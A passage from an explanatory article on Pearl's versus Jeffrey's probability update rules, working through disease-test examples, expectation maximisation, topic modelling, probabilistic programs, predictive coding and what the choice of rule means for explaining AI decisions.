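Updating with either rule makes the evidence more likely, as measured by that rule's own likelihood. In the three-test example, the Jeffrey likelihood rises from 0.3116 to 0.322 after a Jeffrey update, and the Pearl likelihood rises from 0.2858 to 0.2861 after a Pearl update. For Jeffrey's rule, this restates the 2021 theorem, because Jacobs and Stein show that, for a given set of results, a higher Jeffrey likelihood always goes with a lower divergence between the observed proportions and the prediction.

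The guarantee disappears if someone computes the likelihood in one way and updates in the other:

| | Before updating | After Jeffrey's rule | After Pearl's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey likelihood | 0.3116 | 0.322 | 0.3081 |
| Pearl likelihood | 0.2858 | 0.2847 | 0.2861 |

Anyone who mixes the rules in this example finds the evidence less likely after learning from it than before. This happens because the two rules move the probability of disease in opposite directions. It doesn't happen with every test, and Jacobs says he picked the numbers to produce this result. Mixing the rules would be a mistake even if both likelihoods rose, because it assumes several people in one half of the calculation and a single person in the other.

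Jacobs sent the three-test problem to a small group of academic colleagues to see how specialists would solve it, and seventeen replied. Those in AI mostly used Pearl's likelihood with Pearl's update, which is a consistent combination. Those in medical statistics mostly used Jeffrey's likelihood, and several explained that they took the tests to be independent. None of them then used Jeffrey's update, which seemed unfamiliar to them. Three combined Jeffrey's likelihood with Pearl's update, apparently untroubled that the likelihood fell.

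Jacobs says the numbers are too small for general conclusions. The respondents were also his colleagues, and people who answer such a request may differ from those who don't. The replies do show that experts can disagree about a short problem with three test results.

### Which answer is right for the three tests

Jacobs finds Jeffrey's answer more sensible in this example. He reasons that the prior predicts a positive result about two times in five, and two out of three is more than that, so the probability of disease should go up.

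This reasoning is wrong for a single patient. A positive result is 2.25 times as likely if the patient is sick (0.9 against 0.4), while a negative result is six times as likely if the patient is healthy (0.6 against 0.1). Two positives multiply the odds of disease by about 5.1 and the negative divides them by 6, so the probability of disease correctly falls from 5% to 4.3%. With this test, the probability rises only if more than about 69% of the results are positive. The population's average rate of 42.5% is the wrong benchmark because no individual tests positive at that rate. A sick person tests positive 90% of the time and a healthy person 40%. Jacobs associates Pearl's rule with clinical work and Jeffrey's with epidemiology, so by his own classification Pearl's rule is the right one for a question about one patient.

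Jeffrey's 7.3% is correct if three different people took one test each. The two who tested positive each have a 10.6% chance of being sick, and the third, who tested negative, has a 0.9% chance. If someone picks one of the three at random without looking at the result, the chance that this person is sick is 7.3%. Jacobs and Stein prove that, in general, drawing a group from the prior, conditioning on the group's results by Bayes' rule and then picking a member at random gives the Jeffrey update. On this reading, both rules are applications of Bayes' rule, and they differ in whether the tests all measure one person's health or each measure a different person's.

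Another difficulty is that a single Jeffrey update depends only on the proportions of the results, not on their number, so 2,000 positives out of 3,000 tests give the same 7.3% as two out of three. If the prevalence really is 5%, then 7.3% is still the average probability of disease among the 3,000 people. But at that prevalence we would expect about 1,275 positives, and 2,000 is so far above this that it is unreasonable to keep believing both the 5% and the description of the test. If the test is as described, the prevalence in the group must be about 53%, and repeated Jeffrey updates also lead to this figure. With only three people, two positives are unremarkable and do not justify a jump to 53%, but repeated updates still make it because they too depend only on the proportions. To give 3,000 results more weight than three, one can assign a probability to each possible prevalence and condition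 on all the results together, which is Pearl's method applied to the prevalence instead of to a patient.

Pearl's rule does respond to the amount of data. When all the tests are on one patient, each further set of two positives and a negative multiplies the odds of disease by 0.84, so after 3,000 tests the probability is practically zero. With the better test that Jacobs and Stein use, each set multiplies the odds by 34, so the same proportion of positives makes disease practically certain. They warn that multiplying so many probabilities soon produces unmanageably small numbers, though adding logarithms avoids this when there are only a few possibilities to compare. A more serious problem for a doctor is that the calculation assumes each test errs independently of the others. If something in a patient's blood causes a false positive every time, repeating the test adds almost no evidence.

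## The two rules in learning algorithms, AI tools and theories of the mind

Repeated Jeffrey updates can estimate how common a disease is in a group if one already knows how the test behaves. Often one doesn't, and has to learn both the hidden distribution (how common the disease is) and the channel (how the test behaves) from the same observations. Expectation maximisation, a standard algorithm in statistics and machine learning, does this, and Jacobs has shown that it contains a Jeffrey update. He has also compared Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules with a third one, which some theorists use to describe how the brain learns.

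### Expectation maximisation

Suppose someone repeatedly draws one of three biased coins from a bag, tosses it 25 times, writes down the number of heads and puts the coin back. A second person sees the list of numbers but not the coins, and wants to work out how often each coin was drawn and how biased it is. This would be easy if the list also showed which coin had produced each number.

Expectation maximisation starts from a guess about the coins and then repeats two steps. Teh, in *Probabilistic and Bayesian Machine Learning*, describes the first as filling in the hidden values from their posterior and the second as maximising the likelihood as if nothing were hidden. Here, the first step uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each coin produced each number. The second step treats these probabilities as fractional counts, so a number with a 70% chance of coming from coin A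 counts as 0.7 of a result for A. The totals give new estimates of each coin's frequency and bias.

*A principled approach to Expectation Maximisation and Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Jacobs, 2023) restates the algorithm in terms of channels. The coins are the hidden possibilities, their estimated frequencies are the prior, and their biases determine a channel from coins to numbers of heads. The evidence is the proportion of the list that each number makes up. A Jeffrey update sends this evidence through the reversed channel to give the new frequencies. Jacobs counts the whole update as part of the expectation step, which he had already written about in *Learning along a channel* (2019). In Teh's description, the averaging belongs to the second step because averaging re-estimates the frequencies, but the calculation is the same.

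The restatement also shows why the algorithm improves. Its goal is a low divergence between the data and the prediction, though Jacobs says the literature hardly ever states this explicitly. The theorem about Jeffrey's rule guarantees that the new frequencies do not raise the divergence when the biases are held fixed. The algorithm then holds the frequencies fixed and chooses the biases that give the lowest divergence, so this step cannot raise it either.

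Jacobs tried this on 1,000 numbers that he had sampled from three such coins:

| Round | Divergence | Estimated frequencies | Estimated biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.853 | 0.477, 0.354, 0.169 | 0.235, 0.389, 0.691 |
| 1 | 0.326 | 0.353, 0.350, 0.297 | 0.159, 0.460, 0.754 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.321, 0.454, 0.225 | 0.128, 0.478, 0.812 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.311, 0.515, 0.174 | 0.122, 0.488, 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.309, 0.535, 0.156 | 0.121, 0.493, 0.898 |
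| True values | | 0.333, 0.500, 0.167 | 0.125, 0.500, 0.900 |

The algorithm can improve its estimates at every step and still miss the best answer. Teh notes that it finds only a local maximum of the likelihood, so the result can depend on the starting guess. For example, if the first guess gives all three coins the same bias, each number on the list is equally likely whichever coin produced it. The estimated frequencies then never change, and the estimated biases stay equal.

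The repeated Jeffrey update that moved the disease rate from 1% towards 88% is expectation maximisation with a fixed channel. With 80% of a large group testing positive, each round also changes the prediction and the divergence:

| Round | Estimated disease rate | Predicted positives | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 5.9% | 1.78 |
| 1 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 57.6% | 54.0% | 0.148 |
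| 3 | 79.4% | 72.5% | 0.015 |
| 4 | 84.6% | 76.9% | 0.003 |
| Limit | 88.2% | 80.0% | 0 |

The first round achieves little because, when only 1% of people have the disease, most positive results come from healthy people. By the third round, a positive result has a 96% chance of coming from a sick person.

An algorithm that can change the test's error rates as well as the distribution can match the data at once. Jacobs (2025), in *Pearl’s & Jeffrey’s update rules in probabilistic learning*, calls this "ideal EM". The algorithm makes a Jeffrey update, then reverses the reversed channel, using the observed proportions as the prior. The new channel and the updated distribution together predict exactly those proportions.

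In the disease test, this gives a disease rate of 12.3% and a test that is positive for 99.8% of sick people and 77.2% of healthy people. These figures predict 80% positives, most of them false, but infinitely many other combinations also predict 80%. A perfect match is therefore not evidence that the algorithm has found the true rates. The coin problem is easier because each coin must produce a binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in independent tosses with one fixed bias. Jacobs enforces this by calculating each coin's average number of heads under the new channel and using the binomial distribution with that average. In a second example, with 50 tosses per number, ten rounds brought all the biases to within 0.005 of their true values.

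### Finding the topics of documents

Latent Dirichlet Allocation is an algorithm for finding topics in a collection of documents. It treats each document as a set of word counts and learns two channels. One gives each document a distribution over topics, and the other gives each topic a distribution over words. The algorithm is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over distributions that it uses as a prior for these mixtures.

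Jacobs puts Jeffrey's rule "at the heart" of this algorithm too. The problem resembles the one with the coins, but topics replace the coins and words replace the numbers. Suppose the current estimate for a document is half sport and half politics, and "match" makes up 3% of the words about sport and 1% of the words about politics. Bayes' rule then gives each "match" in the document a 75% chance of belonging to sport. Averaging such posteriors over all the document's words is a Jeffrey update, which gives a new estimate of the document's mix of topics.

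Jeffrey's rule suits this problem because each word can have its own topic, just as each person in a group has their own state of health. Under Pearl's rule, one topic would have to produce every word, which suits a program that puts each document into a single category, such as spam or not spam. Jacobs and Stein point out that the multinomial naive Bayes classifier, a standard method for such sorting, uses Pearl's likelihood.

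### The rules as computer programs

Jacobs and Stein got their figures of 64%, 9% and 33% for two positive tests and one negative from three short programs in WebPPL, a language for probability models. They used the better test, which is positive for 90% of sick people and 5% of healthy people. One way to run such a program is to simulate many cases, throw away those that don't fit the evidence and count how many of the rest have the disease.

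- **Repeated conditioning (64%).** The program draws one person and simulates three tests on that person. It keeps the case only if the results are positive, positive and negative.
- **One soft observation (9%).** The program picks one of the three reported results at random as a target, draws a person and simulates one test. If the test does not match the target, the program discards both and starts again.
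- **Jeffrey's rule (33%).** The program picks a target in the same way, but if the test does not match, it keeps the target and draws new people until one of them does.

The second and third programs differ only in when they replace the target, like the doorman's two ways of using his display. Only 9.25% of people in this population test positive, so a case with a positive target is usually rejected. In the second program, positive targets make up two-thirds of the attempts but only 17% of the accepted cases. The third program keeps each target until a case matches it, so two-thirds of the accepted cases have positive targets.

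The third program wraps a complete inference inside another one. Jacobs and Stein describe this as "reasoning about reasoning", and researchers also use it to model how people think about each other's thoughts. WebPPL has a built-in command for conditioning, so Pearl's rule takes no special effort, but Jeffrey's rule requires the extra layer. If a programmer leaves that layer out, the program still runs but gives the wrong answer.

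Large data sets are a problem for repeated conditioning except, as Jacobs and Stein mention, when the prior is conjugate. Conditioning then changes only a few parameters of the distribution and keeps its general form. For example, someone who at first considers every bias of a coin equally likely need only count the heads and tails, however many tosses there are. Jacobs has the impression that statisticians use Jeffrey's rule except in such situations.

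### Jeffrey's rule as an approximation

Jacobs and Stein derive Jeffrey's rule in another way, through variational inference, which replaces a complicated distribution with the closest one from a simpler family. Here, the complicated distribution describes a whole group of people after their test results are known. The group starts as independent draws from the prior, but conditioning on the results generally changes this, because the people who tested positive now have a different chance of being sick from those who tested negative.

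Jacobs and Stein prove that the Jeffrey update is the single distribution that best describes the group if one still treats its members as independent draws. They measure how close this approximation is by the KL divergence from the true distribution over groups to the approximation.

As an approximation, the Jeffrey update preserves the expected number of sick people but discards the information about who they are. In a group of two with one positive and one negative result, the test above gives one member a 48.6% chance of being sick and the other 0.6%. Jeffrey's rule gives the average, 24.6%, which is right for a member picked at random. Treating the two members as independent draws at 24.6% would give a 6% chance that both are sick, but the actual chance is only about 0.3%.

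### Predictive coding and the free-energy update

Predictive coding is a theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, according to which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report, compares its predictions with the actual input and revises its internal model to reduce the errors. Jacobs related both rules to this theory in 2021. Researchers in predictive coding often measure prediction errors by KL divergence, which Jeffrey's rule is guaranteed not to increase.

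They do not explicitly use Jeffrey's rule, however. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs examines a rule that he takes from a 2023 paper on active inference by Sean Tull, Johannes Kleiner and Toby St Clere Smithe. It chooses the belief with the lowest variational free energy, a quantity that combines how far the belief is from the posteriors with how surprising the observations are. For a prior ω, a channel s and observed proportions τ, the new probability of each hidden possibility x is proportional to

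ω(x) × Π s(x)(y)^τ(y)

where Π means that one multiplies over all observations y. Where Jeffrey's rule takes the ordinary average of the posteriors for the separate observations, the free-energy update takes their geometric average and rescales it to add up to one. With a single certain observation, it too reduces to Bayes' rule.

Jacobs tests the update on the disease that 5% of people have, using the weaker test, which is positive for 90% of sick people and 40% of healthy people. With one positive and one negative result, each exponent is one half, so the prior probability of being sick is multiplied by √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and that of being healthy by √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. The probability of disease falls from 5% to 3.1%. The predicted share of positives falls from 42.5% to 41.6%, further from the observed 50%, and the divergence rises from 0.0164 to 0.0208.

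Jacobs tried every combination of one to ten positive and one to ten negative results, and reports that the divergence failed to fall in 37 of the 100 cases. The correct number appears to be 45. Exactly 37 failures occur among the 81 combinations with one to nine results of each kind, so his program may have stopped at nine instead of ten. Either number supports his point. He calls the result "puzzling" for a theory about correcting errors.

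The failures occur when between 42.5% and about 69% of the results are positive, which is more than the prior predicts but not enough to suggest that a single patient with those results is sick. The free-energy update moves the odds in the same direction as Pearl's rule, but only as far as one average observation would. It therefore lowers the probability of disease in these cases, while Jeffrey's rule raises it.

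The free-energy update also minimises a different quantity from the one Jacobs tests. It minimises the average divergence of the new belief from the posteriors for the separate observations. The table compares the two measures for one positive and one negative result, using logarithms to base 2 as Jacobs does here. (Natural logarithms would make every divergence about 31% smaller.)

| | Probability of disease | Divergence between data and prediction | Average divergence from the posteriors |
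|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 5.0% | 0.0164 | 0.0484 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 5.7% | 0.0148 | 0.0543 |
| Free-energy update | 3.1% | 0.0208 | 0.0413 |
| Pearl's rule | 1.9% | 0.0239 | 0.0451 |

The free-energy update succeeds by its own measure, while Jeffrey's rule makes things worse by that measure. The two are still closely related, because both choose the new belief that has the lowest average divergence with the posteriors. They differ in the order of the divergence: the free-energy update puts the new belief first, and Jeffrey's rule puts the posteriors first.

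Jacobs regards the free-energy update as an approximation to Jeffrey's rule because a belief's average divergence from the posteriors is never less than its divergence from the Jeffrey update. Keeping the average small therefore limits the divergence from the Jeffrey update. But the belief that minimises the average need not be the Jeffrey update, and in this example the two lie on opposite sides of the prior.

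Jacobs concludes that predictive coding should use Jeffrey's rule if it aims to correct errors. That conclusion depends on what the observations are about. If both results come from one patient, the correct probability is Pearl's 1.9%, and the free-energy update comes closer to it than Jeffrey's rule does. A brain that receives several signals from the same object is in a similar position, so reducing the divergence would be the wrong goal. The free-energy update still undercounts the evidence, since ten positives and ten negatives have the same effect as one of each. Jacobs proves that this update never lowers Pearl's likelihood but never raises it by more than Pearl's rule does.

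Efficiency is one reason to use approximations in this field. The free-energy update needs only one rescaling, whereas Jeffrey's rule needs a separate one for each kind of observation, and these rescalings can be hard to calculate for continuous quantities.

### Whether the mind follows Jeffrey's rule

Jacobs has conjectured that the human mind may be a "Jeffreyan" engine, and in his 2025 talk he put it as "My bet is on Jeffrey". His two reasons are that predictive coding emphasises correcting errors and that people are sensitive to the order in which they receive information. Order also affects the result of Jeffrey's rule, but not of Pearl's. His favourite example is the pair of sentences "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". In this order, Bob seems to visit because Alice is sick. In the opposite order, readers may wonder whether Bob made her sick.

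The example is weak evidence for Jeffrey's rule. People usually tell events in the order in which they happened, so the order of the sentences carries information. Someone who used Pearl's rule and took this into account would also reach different conclusions about Bob depending on the order. Better evidence would come from an experiment in which the order carried no information and people's final beliefs differed by the amounts that Jeffrey's rule predicts.

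Jacobs also gives a possible reason to use Pearl's rule in predictive coding. He associates the rule with several tests on one person, and in predictive coding all the updates happen in one person's mind. This does not settle the question either, because one mind can learn about many separate objects. Jacobs concludes in his 2024 paper that it is not yet mathematically settled which rule predictive coding should use. He has also said that differences in language and methods make it hard to reach cognition researchers.

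### What the difference means for AI systems

In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs notes that update mechanisms may determine whether someone gets a mortgage or a medical treatment, and asks how anyone will explain such decisions without understanding the rules behind them. Suppose a hospital treats everyone whose probability of disease is above 10%. In the first example, someone was "80% sure" that a patient's test was positive. That patient would get treatment under Jeffrey's rule, which gives a 12.3% probability of disease, but not under Pearl's, which gives 3.1%. To explain the decision, the hospital would need to know which rule its software used and what "80%" meant as an input to that software.

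Inference software should therefore state which rule it applies. It should also prompt users to specify whether an uncertain figure is a final belief or the strength of new evidence, and whether several observations concern one case or many. Using software does not remove these questions. Four of the AI specialists who answered Jacobs's three-test problem used it, but they first had to turn the problem into a formal model, which already involves choosing an interpretation.

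The same choice arises when several AI agents share their beliefs. An agent that adopts another's probability outright, as in the design by Valtorta and colleagues, discards its own evidence unless the sender has already accounted for that evidence.

Jacobs's longer-term aim is a symbolic logic for probability, with separate derivation rules for each kind of update. He thinks explainable AI, which tries to give people understandable reasons for what AI systems do, needs such a logic. In 1989 Pearl called for ways to express probabilistic reasoning in linguistic terms, and in 2025 Jacobs called it embarrassing that no such logic yet existed.
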